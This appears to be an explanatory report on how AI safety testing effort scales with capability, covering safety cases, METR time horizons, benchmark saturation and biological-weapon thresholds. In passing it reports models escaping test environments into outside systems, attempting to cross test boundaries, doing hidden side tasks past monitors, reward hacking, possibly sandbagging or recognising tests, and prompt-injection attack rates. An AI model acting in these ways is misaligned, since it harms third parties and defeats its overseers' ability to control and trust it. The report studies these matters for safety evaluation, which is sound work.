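# Must AI safety testing grow with model capability, and by how much?

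## Safety testing and how its effort can be counted

AI safety testing means finding out what an AI model can do and how it behaves before people decide whether to train it further, use it or release it. Most of these models are large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and now also act as agents that pursue a given goal by writing and running code, operating other software and browsing the web. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic do much of the testing themselves. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and independent organisations such as METR, a research group that measures what AI agents can do, also test some models.

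Testers gather evidence for a safety claim, which is a statement that a model, used in a stated way, will not cause more than a stated level of harm. A developer might claim, for example, that the public version of a model will not give someone with basic scientific training meaningful help towards a chemical weapon. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, for such a claim. The practice comes from older industries, including nuclear power and aviation (*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapted it to AI, with separate kinds of argument for a model that cannot do the harm, a model that protections prevent from doing it, and a model that could do it but can be trusted not to. Full safety cases for AI are not yet routine, and in September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described them as an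 aspiration and acknowledged that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors.

### Kinds of test

In a call for better evaluations, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy defines a benchmark as a standardised set of tasks used repeatedly to measure models, and a task as a single problem within it. It uses "evaluation" for the whole process, from choosing tasks to reporting results. A benchmark important to this report is the suite of 170 software and research tasks that Kwa, West and colleagues assembled at METR for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). One of its tasks is to write a Python script that converts data files from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. It takes a skilled person 56 minutes, and a program scores the result.

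Red-teaming means searching for failures by trying to cause them, as an attacker would. A red team may spend days rewording a forbidden request until the model complies. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists what the organisers must decide beforehand, including which threat to recreate, which vulnerability to look for and what will count as success. Red-teaming produces a list of failures and has no natural end, unlike a benchmark, which ends when the model has attempted every task. Someone therefore has to decide when the team has looked hard enough.

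In a human trial, researchers measure what people can do with the model's help. The usual form is the uplift study, which compares how well people carry out a harmful task, or a harmless stand-in for one, with and without AI. The *International AI Safety Report* likens these studies to the trials that researchers run on a new medicine, under increasingly realistic conditions, before it goes on sale.

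### From a test result to a release

Most large developers have published a frontier safety policy, which sets out how the company will keep the risks of its strongest models acceptable. Under these policies, developers typically test models during training, before deployment and after deployment, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Test results usually affect decisions through capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger more scrutiny and stronger safeguards once a model passes them, as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes.

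OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two such levels. The company does not release a model at the "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced its risks. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development, even if it plans no release. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that in 2026 the company first judged that its model Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. After further evaluations, it concluded in September that Astra did reach that level, which meant stronger safeguards.

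Anthropic went through a similar exercise in the same month for two configurations of one model, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. In its *System Card* (2026) for the pair, the company judged "with some uncertainty" that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to synthesise a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not functionally replace the rare experts needed for a novel weapon. It released Fable 5.1 to the public with the same biological safeguards as the previous model, and restricted Mythos 5.1, whose safeguards are looser, to vetted users.

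Test results are only one input to these decisions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also lists outside research, consultation with experts, monitoring after release and incident investigations as inputs to a risk assessment. A model also faces more than one decision. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document.

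### Elicitation and test-time compute

A low score can mean that the model lacks an ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability in a test, through prompts, tools, computing power or further training. METR begins each evaluation with elicitation, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The staff use a small practice set of tasks to choose a scaffold (the software that gives the model its tools and manages its steps) and to fix failures unrelated to ability. They run the larger test set only after this work is done.

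One resource testers can increase is test-time compute, the computing a model uses while it works on a task. It is usually counted in tokens, the pieces of text the model reads and writes. METR's review of capability metrics therefore treats a score as a curve, s(x), where x is the amount of tokens, time or money spent on the attempt. One score at a reasonable budget is enough if the curve flattens early, but if the curve keeps climbing, a score means little unless the budget is reported with it.

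### How a time horizon is fitted

Asking whether testing must grow with capability requires a numerical measure of capability. The most widely used is the time horizon, the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by the time a human expert needs. It reflects how difficult the work is rather than how long the model runs, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

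Kwa and colleagues first timed people. They used more than 800 attempts by skilled professionals, 2,529 hours of work in all, and for each task took the geometric mean of the successful times; for 21 tasks they relied on researchers' estimates. Then they had each model attempt each task about eight times, and turned every result into a success or a failure. Finally they fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 1 to near 0 as tasks get longer. With natural logarithms, their formula can be rearranged as

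p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the probability of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and p is one half, whatever β is. The fitting procedure looks for the h and β that best match the observed successes and failures.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) discusses Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025 with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Those two points imply a β of about 1, which means the odds of success equal the 50% horizon divided by the length of the task. Doubling the length of the task halves the odds, so this model should complete about a third of two-hour tasks. The same curve gives a 99% horizon of under 40 seconds and a 5% horizon of about 18 hours, but neither is well measured. METR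 does not report a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The 5% horizon is more worrying for safety because an attacker who can retry may accept one success in twenty attempts.

How much retrying would help depends on how a model's successes are spread across tasks. METR looked at how GPT-5, a later OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying the tasks it always failed would presumably not have helped.

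Another limit is that the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear instructions and automatic scoring. Models do worse on messier work. The time a human needs also depends on who does the task. On real maintenance tasks from METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it.

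### The parts of evaluation effort

Evaluation effort is the computing, expert hours, calendar time and money that testers spend to gather the evidence for a safety claim. For a benchmark, the bill in money is roughly

total cost = (tasks × attempts per task × cost per attempt) + cost of building the tasks

The bracketed term is the effort of running the test, which testers must repeat for every model. They can spread the effort of building the test over every model they later test with it, for as long as the tasks remain hard enough to be informative.

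Kwa and colleagues gave each model eight attempts at each of 170 tasks, or about 1,360 runs per model. METR now makes six attempts per task, about 1,000 runs in all, and limits the tokens and time for each run. The cost of a run depends mostly on how much test-time compute the testers allow. They have to justify that limit because setting it too low makes a model look weaker than it is.

Expert hours enter the formula in several places. Experts write the tasks and other experts attempt them, which counts toward the effort of building the tests. Long tasks take especially many hours. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that when METR enlarged its suite to 228 tasks in January 2026, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the others. Experts also repeat the elicitation for each model and read the results. METR's reviewers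 check for reward hacks, cases where a model earned the score without doing the task as intended. The roughly 1,000 runs in an evaluation should in theory take about a day, but in practice an evaluation takes at least one to two weeks because equipment breaks, tasks need repair and people have to review what the software flagged.

Containment is another, newer cost. A test of hacking ability can do damage if the model escapes the test environment. 日本時事新聞 reports that in July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then tightened security in the environments where it trains and evaluates its strongest models. This took substantial engineering work and caused significant costs and delays, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold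 over cyber risks*. Most of that spending goes on infrastructure that many tests share, so it is better counted in the cost of building than in the cost of a single attempt.

### The growth exponent

If effort is proportional to capability raised to some power b, then b is the growth exponent. Doubling capability doubles the effort when b is 1 and makes no difference when b is 0. In a hypothetical example, an evaluation costs $100,000 today, and a later model is ten times as capable by whatever measure the testers use.

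| Growth exponent b | Effort multiplies by | New cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $100,000 |
| 0.5 | about 3.2 | about $316,000 |
| 1 | 10 | $1 million |
| 2 | 100 | $10 million |

After a second tenfold step, the evaluation costs $1 million if b is 0.5 and $1 billion if b is 2.

Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons doubled every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025, a rate that produces a tenfold rise in just under two years. The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimated that the pace in early 2026 was about tenfold per year, though its author expected a slowdown.

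The running cost is a product, so the exponents of its factors add up. If the number of tasks stays the same, attempts per task grow with an exponent of 0.5, and computing per attempt grows with an exponent of 1, then the running cost grows with an exponent of 1.5. The cost of building tasks may have a different exponent, and the cost with the larger exponent eventually makes up most of the total. A smooth power law is a simplification, because effort can jump when a model crosses a threshold and its developer has to test safeguards that earlier models did not need.

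### Three questions about growth

"Must testing grow?" can mean at least three things. One is whether total spending on testing will rise. It probably will if companies release more models and governments set up more testing bodies, and those changes could raise it tenfold even if b is 0. Another is whether each new model gets more testing than the last. That depends partly on budgets, deadlines and how inadequate the previous round was. When METR enlarged its test suite, the upper end of its uncertainty range for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. The extra testing reduced uncertainty about a model whose capability had not changed.

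The growth exponent, b, describes how the effort needed to support a safety claim changes as capability rises, with the claim's level of harm, tolerated failure rate and degree of certainty held fixed. Spending records alone cannot show this, because a developer with a flat testing budget may be getting weaker evidence for each model. When prices fall, the cost in dollars can also stay level while the number of tokens rises, so it matters whether b refers to dollars or tokens.

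How capability is measured matters even more, because there is no single scale. METR's review of metrics covers about ten, including the score at a fixed budget, the budget needed for a fixed score, and several comparisons with human effort. Some choices make no difference to the exponent b. If using slower human experts doubled every time horizon, the ratio between two models' horizons would stay the same, and so would b. The choice between 50% and 80% success hardly matters either, since Kwa and colleagues found almost identical doubling times for both.

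The choice of benchmark can greatly change the estimate of b. On METR's own tasks, the time horizons of 2024 models doubled about every 143 days. On SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software repairs, they doubled about every 70 days, perhaps because the human completion times assigned to its easiest tasks were too short. If the testing effort needed for the same confidence had also doubled in 143 days, b would be 1 on METR's tasks and about 0.5 on SWE-bench Verified, even though the models and the testing effort were the same.

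Measures based on human effort also have an upper limit. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and its review notes that some comparisons with people stop giving a usable number once an agent outperforms people at every level of spending. The ratio of human cost to agent cost for the same score still works in that case, so an exponent for the strongest models may eventually have to be based on money instead of human hours.

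## Three kinds of safety claim and the testing each one needs

The arguments that Clymer and colleagues distinguished support three kinds of safety claim. An inability claim is that the model cannot do the harmful thing. A safeguard claim is that protections, such as filters that block dangerous requests, prevent the harm. A disposition claim is that the model will not choose to do harm that it could do. Each kind needs its own evidence, so how rising capability affects testing depends on which claim the developer is making.

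*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence and arguments, where an argument is the rule that links a piece of evidence to a claim. If a model fails most of a set of virology tasks, that result is evidence for the claim that it cannot help anyone build a biological weapon, but someone still has to argue that a weapon-builder would need the skills in those tasks. Outsiders can rarely check such arguments because developers who announce that a red team found no dangerous ability above a threshold almost never publish the test protocol or the reasons for the threshold, according to *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026).

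### The evidence behind each claim

For an inability claim, testers measure what the model can do with its protections removed. Anthropic (2026) ran its dangerous-capability tests for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on Mythos 5.1, the less restricted of the two, so that the results would reflect the underlying model.

A safeguard claim assumes the model has the ability. Testers attack the complete system, including its filters, and record how often and how badly it fails. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the successors to those two models are also one model with different safeguards and access. One round of ability tests can therefore serve both. The claim for Fable depends on filters, which testers have to attack, while the claim for Mythos depends partly on the vetting of customers, which no test of the model can check.

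Safeguards can also change while the model stays the same. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work in areas such as virology and toxicology. A change that large calls for retesting the safeguards, but not the model's knowledge of biology.

Disposition claims need evidence about what a model does when it has an opportunity to cause harm. To test Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic had another Claude model build scenarios that tempted Opus 5.5 to cross the boundaries of its test environment. It tried to cross them in 1.5% of cases, all of which Anthropic rated as low severity. Tests like this cover only the situations that somebody thought to build, so developers add indirect evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that severe, pervasive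 and undetected misalignment (behaviour that the company did not intend) is "very unlikely". It gives four grounds: experience with earlier models, experience with adversarially designed training, the training processes used, and a direct assessment of the models. Each ground alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger conclusion depends on the four not sharing a flaw. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which could weaken more than one of the grounds.

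A single test score can mix all three kinds of evidence. Anthropic tested whether its models could carry out a harmful side task without an automated monitor catching them. On one test, when the monitor could not read the model's reasoning, Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, succeeded 6% of the time, compared with 49% for Opus 5.5. Anthropic says Haiku scored low partly because it often declined to try, which is a matter of disposition, and partly because the monitor caught most of its attempts, which reflects both the safeguard and Haiku's limited skill at hiding. The 6% would only weakly support an inability claim, because further training or a different prompt might make Haiku more willing to try.

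### One success and many failures

Proving that a model has an ability is much easier than ruling it out. If a model breaks into a test computer once, and the testers confirm that it did not come across the answer, it can break into that computer. If it fails a hundred times, the cause may still be poor elicitation or bad luck. A model with a 1% chance of success on each independent attempt will fail ten times in a row about 90% of the time.

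Testers have to use harmless stand-ins, or proxy tasks, for the most dangerous abilities, so even a model's success is limited evidence that it has the ability. A top score on a biology quiz does not prove that a model can help build a weapon, but the developer then needs some other way to argue that it cannot, as Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* pointed out in early 2025. As a precaution, developers may then stop claiming that the model lacks the ability, even without proof that it has it.

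Evaluators also need to justify inferring that a model is safe from its failure on a proxy task. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) identify three assumptions evaluators make about an existing model and ask whether anyone can justify them. Their answers differ between misuse by people and harm by a model acting on its own.

| Assumption | Misuse by people | A model acting on its own |
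|---|---|---|
| Testers have considered every route to harm | Perhaps justifiable with expert help, but hard where the attacker is a state | Much harder, because a model may notice routes that people miss |
| A model that fails the proxy task cannot do the dangerous task | Perhaps justifiable if testers know the subject as well as attackers do | No clear way, because a model may succeed by an inhuman route |
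| Testers have brought out the model's full ability | Perhaps justifiable if testers have more access to the model than users do | No clear way, because a model may underperform deliberately |

More trials do little to support the first two assumptions, because running a test ten thousand times will not reveal a route to harm that the testers left out of it. Testers have to work out how harm could come about, which is called threat modelling, and check that the proxy tasks are necessary steps towards that harm.

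Developers also use tests on today's model to judge whether the next one will be safe to train. Barnett and Thiergart list seven assumptions behind that practice. Three are versions of the ones in the table, applied to future threats and to precursors, the abilities that evaluators expect to see before the dangerous ones. The other four are that precursors come first, that the gap before the dangerous ability is wide enough for testers to act, that evaluators track everything that raises capability, and that their forecasts are accurate. Barnett and Thiergart think tracking may be feasible. They argue that nobody can yet rigorously justify assuming that precursors come first or that the gap is wide enough, and that forecasters have no track record.

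The gap between a precursor and the dangerous capability affects how often developers must test. Suppose the precursor appears at half the dangerous level of capability, and capability doubles every 207 days, the rate that Kwa and colleagues measured up to early 2025. Testers then have 207 days to find the precursor and respond. If progress is twice as fast, they have to test twice as often, so testing costs more overall even if each round costs the same.

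Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish and justify their assumptions, with review by outside experts, and to halt development if the justification is inadequate. This rule would be severe, since by their own account no developer could currently satisfy it for a model capable of acting autonomously.

### How effort rises and falls around a threshold

For one inability claim, the effort depends on how close the model is to the danger threshold. Suppose a developer decides that a model is dangerous if it can complete more than half of some large class of tasks. The test needs enough independent tasks for its margin of error to be no wider than the gap between the model's true success rate, p, and the threshold, p₀. With 95% confidence, that number is about

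n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / (p₀ − p)²

Testing a model with a true success rate of 30% takes about 20 tasks, rising to about 380 at 45% and about 9,600 at 49%. Above the 50% threshold the number falls again, to 380 at 55% and 20 at 70%. The growth exponent for this claim is therefore positive below the threshold and negative above it. At exactly 50% no number of tasks is enough, so in practice a developer abandons the claim before the required number peaks.

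Anthropic's tests for biological and chemical weapons have roughly followed this course. The company applied its two thresholds to Mythos 5.1. CB-1 covers significant help with a known weapon, and CB-2 covers replacing the rare experts needed for a novel one.

In 2025, when Claude Opus 4 was near an earlier version of the lower threshold, Anthropic reported ten kinds of biology test, including trials with human participants, red-teaming by experts and long virology tasks. One of the ten was aimed at the next level up. The company still could not rule out that the model could significantly help someone build a weapon, so it released the model with stronger safeguards.

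By September 2026 the same question took much less work. Anthropic treated Opus 5.5 as reaching CB-1 because it was broadly as capable as earlier models that the company already treated that way. For Haiku 5.5, released the following month, it ran only automated tests, without experts or participants, because the model was "not at the frontier". Judging Haiku against CB-2 also took little work, since stronger models had already fallen short of that threshold and Anthropic inferred that a weaker one would too. That inference is reasonable but could be wrong, because Haiku did better than two of the stronger models on one part of one test, predicting the properties of RNA sequences.

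The most labor-intensive testing now concerns CB-2. In the system card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic judged that the model did not reach this threshold because it had not improved on several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below it. Expert red-teamers found that the model struggled to produce new ideas and made scientific errors that users from other specialities did not notice. Automated tests have not kept up with this kind of question. When MCNAIR reviewed the decision on Mythos 5.1, it noted that Anthropic depended on labor-intensive evaluations and found that the newest automated test for CB-2 dated from May 2026.

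In November, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 was also below CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz 2026) quotes the results from its system card. Participants worked with the model on two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare earths. In the first scenario, 13 of 16 participants thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of 16 in the second. Graders estimated that reproducing the submitted work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5 about seven weeks earlier. However, no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still made subtle and pervasive errors of judgement. Teams also had operational problems that came from the product and its tools, and not necessarily from the model, so the low scores are somewhat weaker evidence that the model is incapable.

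Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but objected that Anthropic had not explained what result would have crossed the threshold, and doubted that the method would catch a sudden advance beforehand. The first objection seems right. Anthropic does give a figure for research engineering, where it expects a model that could substitute for its research staff to score 85% on an internal test. Opus 5.5 scored 55.8%. Without a similar figure for biology, it is hard to know how close a model is to the threshold and so how much testing is enough.

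The wording of the threshold has also changed. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry on a site that tracks companies' policies, records that the definition used to focus on help to moderately resourced teams with expert backing. It now focuses on whether a model could functionally substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification. If the new wording is harder to meet, the same model can be further from the threshold than before, and comparisons of testing effort before and after the change are unreliable.

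Once a developer can no longer claim that its model is unable to do dangerous things, it must rely on a safeguard or disposition claim. Lawrence Chan of METR, quoted in Transformer, described the new argument as "the AI cannot do dangerous things given we're looking at it super hard". One way to test this argument is a control evaluation, in which testers assume that the model is trying to defeat its safety measures and check whether it could succeed. Human red-teamers propose strategies for the model to use. In the same article, Buck Shlegeris, whose organisation Redwood Research develops these tests, predicted that inability arguments would fail within a year. He was about half right, since Anthropic soon could no longer make that argument for known weapons but was still making it for novel ones in November 2026.

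The shift from testing abilities to testing safeguards can begin before a model reaches a capability threshold. Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 expanded biology safeguards, which restrict research that could be used for good or harm, although it had judged the model to be below CB-2. A developer that does this has to test the new safeguards while still running ability tests that take a lot of human work. Total effort can therefore keep rising even though the effort needed to support any one inability claim eventually falls.

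### The argument for growth

The general argument that safety testing must grow with model capability has five premises. They concern all the evidence a developer needs for a widely used model, and each is open to a serious objection.

Once models score near the maximum on a test, it no longer shows the limit of their ability, and experts need longer to write and attempt the harder tasks that replace it. But a danger threshold doesn't necessarily move when models improve, so a good test of that threshold might only have to be built once.

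A more capable agent can make good use of hours of work and millions of tokens, so testers have to set higher limits, and each attempt costs more. But attackers also have limited budgets, and the price of computing can fall fast enough to offset the increase.

Tolerated failure rates fall as the possible harm grows. In its simplest form,

tolerated failure rate = tolerated harm per year / (uses per year × harm per failure)

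If each failure could do ten times as much damage and use stays the same, the tolerated failure rate must be ten times lower. An opponent can reply that limits on a model's actions may cap the damage however capable it is, and that several independent safeguards can reach a very low combined failure rate without anyone measuring it directly. The growth exponent b, as defined earlier, holds the tolerated failure rate fixed, so any growth in testing caused by lowering that rate comes on top of b.

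Failures take longer to find once developers have fixed the easy ones. Anthropic had an automated attacker make 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1 as it operated a computer, and two succeeded. The same number of attempts would have produced about 70 failures at the 2.5% success rate that the company reports for the earlier Fable 5. With only two, Anthropic could not tell whether Fable 5.1 was more robust than Opus 5, which had five successful attacks against it. But attacking tools improve along with the models they attack, and may find rare failures with less human work.

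Finally, passing a test is weaker evidence of safety for a more capable model, which may have ways of causing harm that its testers did not foresee and may be better at recognising a test and behaving differently in it. This is mainly a reason to look for different evidence, for instance in the model's internal workings or in records of its use, because repeating a test that the model can recognise adds little.

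Of these premises, outdated tests and longer attempts mostly affect inability claims, while lower tolerated rates and rarer failures matter most for claims about safeguards and disposition. If the cost per attempt and the number of attempts both grow moderately, b could rise above 1. The argument does not establish that this happens, because cheaper computing, reusable tests and better attack tools have the opposite effect, and only measurement can show which effect is larger.

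### Capability or reach

A more capable AI system doesn't always need more safety testing. A superhuman chess engine could become ten times stronger without needing a new safety test, because it can only choose legal moves, and its developer can confirm this by reading the code. General models have no such limit. Their developers discover what they can do after training, as Lee and colleagues stress when they compare AI with conventional engineering, where designers work to a specification. The chess example therefore doesn't weaken the case for testing general models, but it shows that skill alone isn't the reason to test them.

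In the opposite case, a developer connects a language model to the internet without changing its trained parameters. The model can now send messages, change things on other people's computers and read web pages in which attackers have hidden instructions. Something close to this happened in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a model in the same family as OpenAI's earlier o3. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* describes a product with a browser, a terminal for running code and access to users' outside data, and mentions additional safeguards for risks such as "broader user reach and terminal access". The comparison is imperfect because the agent was a new model, and because tools increase a model's capabilities as well as its access.

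Results for Haiku 5.5 isolate the effect better because they compare the same model across different uses. On a benchmark of attacks through hidden instructions, Anthropic measured the chance that an attacker would succeed within 15 attempts. The chance was 0.2% when the model was coding, 4.0% when it was using software tools and 24.4% when it was operating a computer through the screen. A developer who had tested the model only on coding would have learned very little about whether to let it control a screen.

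A model may also be able to reach more than its developer permits. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes how a Claude model got onto the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. In the escape that reached Hugging Face, OpenAI's models got out of their test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability. Restrictions on a model's actions reduce the need for testing only if they hold, and a more capable model is more likely to find a way around them.

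A model needs both capability and reach to be dangerous. A chess engine would not become dangerous if it had internet access, and a brilliant model would be harmless if it could only output chess moves. The need for testing grows fastest when both increase, which tends to happen because companies give their more capable models more tools and longer tasks. An estimate of b from testing records would therefore need to compare models with the same permissions. Otherwise, it would attribute to capability some of the testing effort caused by wider access.

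## Saturated benchmarks and the cost of harder tasks

To support an inability claim, testers need tasks that the model fails. As models improve, these tasks run out and the test becomes saturated, meaning models score so high that testers can no longer tell them apart or find the limits of their ability. A saturated test still gives a lower bound on ability, since a model that completes every eight-hour task can do eight-hour tasks, but it doesn't give the upper bound that an inability claim requires.

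The time-horizon formula shows how quickly the upper bound disappears. Suppose a model attempts 20 unrelated tasks that would each take a person eight hours, and β is 1, roughly its value for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The odds of success on each task are then h/8, where h is the model's 50% horizon in hours. The table gives the range of h that fits each score, with a 5% chance of error at each end.

| Tasks solved | Lowest plausible horizon | Highest plausible horizon |
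|---|---|---|
| 10 of 20 | 3.5 hours | 18 hours |
| 19 of 20 | 29 hours | about 3,100 hours |
| 20 of 20 | 50 hours | no limit |

With 19 successes, the model's horizon might be a few days or a year and a half of full-time work, and the difference depends on a single failure. A flaw in the task could also have caused that failure. In its January 2026 note *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, METR warns that a benchmark with broken tasks could saturate at 98%. The remaining failures would then look like limits of the models, although the broken tasks caused them.

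When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test made up of interactive environments, in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments and frontier models scored under 1%. Eight months later, in November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one, according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quotes. An inability claim should be judged against the higher score, since anyone with the same software around the model could match it. ARC-AGI-3 does not test a dangerous ability, so no safety claim depended on it. But if a test for hacking or biology saturated this quickly, a developer who relied on it would have less than a year to build a replacement.

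### METR's task suite

METR has had to replace its tests in this way. According to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind its original time horizons mostly took contractors eight hours or less, and it must build much longer ones. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, it added 73, removed 15 and updated 53. The removals and updates were mostly due to confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or easy ways to get the score without doing the work. The new tasks came from HCAST, METR's existing task collection, so the expansion required little new construction. The suite now had more than twice as many tasks lasting eight hours or more, but one fewer of these had a measured human time.

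The larger suite was close to saturation within weeks. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the model had solved 14 of the suite's 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. Cotra, who works at METR, expected her colleagues to struggle to write similar tasks that could measure the best models through the end of the year. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with its warning about measurements above 16 hours.

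A month later, the lack of hard tasks affected a safety judgement. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on its abilities, but could not find one. METR wrote that it would need more hard tasks to do so from capability testing alone. It still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because of mistakes it had observed. The model sometimes misread nuanced instructions, and it chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. METR also found the results consistent with a model roughly on the existing trend, and Anthropic supplied a small amount of further evidence for that view.

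The conclusion may well have been right, but the test gave it limited support. If 38 tasks cannot put an upper bound on a model's capability, their results may be consistent with a model far above the trend as well as one on it. The conclusion therefore depended more on the observed mistakes and on information from Anthropic, which METR had not collected itself.

METR published its next large update on 20 November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America (2026) reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* that the new suite includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended work. Citing coverage in The Information, Faisal (2026) reported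 in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

When the doubling time gets shorter, testers have to write longer tasks. METR mostly writes tasks that models cannot do yet but may be able to do in one or two years. When horizons doubled every seven months, such tasks had to be roughly 3 to 11 times as long as the current horizon. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, they have to be about 10 to 100 times as long. For a model with a horizon of 40 hours, that means tasks of 400 to 4,000 hours, or between ten weeks and two years of one person's work.

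Open-ended tasks offer another way to find failures. In one of the new tasks, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In another, they designed AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Failures like these give testers an upper bound on what models can do, without tasks that last for months. But where success depends on judgement, experts may have to mark every model's answers, which moves some of the expense from building the test to running it.

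### The price of human baselines

Besides writing a long task, testers need a human baseline, a timed attempt by a skilled person, to measure how hard the task is. METR calls both steps "super expensive", and its researchers did as little of each as they could while still getting a robust enough result.

The cost of the baselines can be worked out from five quantities. Suppose the testers want m tasks that are twice as long as the model's horizon, H. If β is 1, the model will fail about two thirds of them. For each task they want successful times from k people. Only a share s of attempts succeed, so each task needs k/s attempts on average. Each attempt takes about 2H hours, at an hourly wage w. Then

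baseline cost = m × (k/s) × 2H × w = 2mkHw/s

If m, k, w and s stay the same, doubling H doubles the cost, so the growth exponent is 1.

In an invented example, testers need three timed successes on each of 50 tasks and pay $100 an hour. If 60% of attempts succeed, they need 250 attempts. At a horizon of 16 hours, each attempt takes 32 hours, so the baselines require 8,000 hours of work and cost $800,000. At a horizon of 40 hours, they require 20,000 hours, about eight times what Kwa and colleagues used for the original time horizons, and cost $2 million.

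The success share of 0.6 is close to METR's result on HCAST, where 61% of baseline attempts succeeded, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). But only 110 of the 189 tasks had at least one success. If every task had received three attempts, each with a 61% chance of success, about 178 tasks would have had at least one. Either the failures were concentrated in particular tasks or many tasks received few attempts.

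If people fail more often on longer tasks, the exponent rises above 1. For example, if the success share halved each time tasks became ten times as long, the exponent would be about 1.3. Wages could raise it further, because the few people who can do the hardest work can charge more for it.

Calendar time may become a problem before money does. At a horizon of 40 hours, a baseline task takes one person two working weeks. At 320 hours it takes 16 weeks, slightly longer than the current doubling time of 3.6 months. By the time the testers had measured how long people take, the best models would have a horizon as long as the tasks and would complete about half of them. If the trend continued from a 40-hour horizon in November 2026, the horizon would reach 320 hours in about 11 months. Hiring more people would let the testers time more tasks at once, but no one would finish a task sooner.

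### Ways the growth could stop

The exponent of 1 applies when testers want to measure the limit of a model's ability, because the tasks then have to get harder as the model improves. Many inability claims instead concern a fixed threshold, for which one good test may be enough. Suppose a developer only wants to show that its model cannot carry out three-week research projects. With the same invented inputs, baselines for 50 tasks of 120 hours cost $3 million, whether the current horizon is 16 hours or 60. The exponent of the building cost is therefore 0 for this claim, although the developer has to spend the $3 million before it knows whether any model will come close to the threshold.

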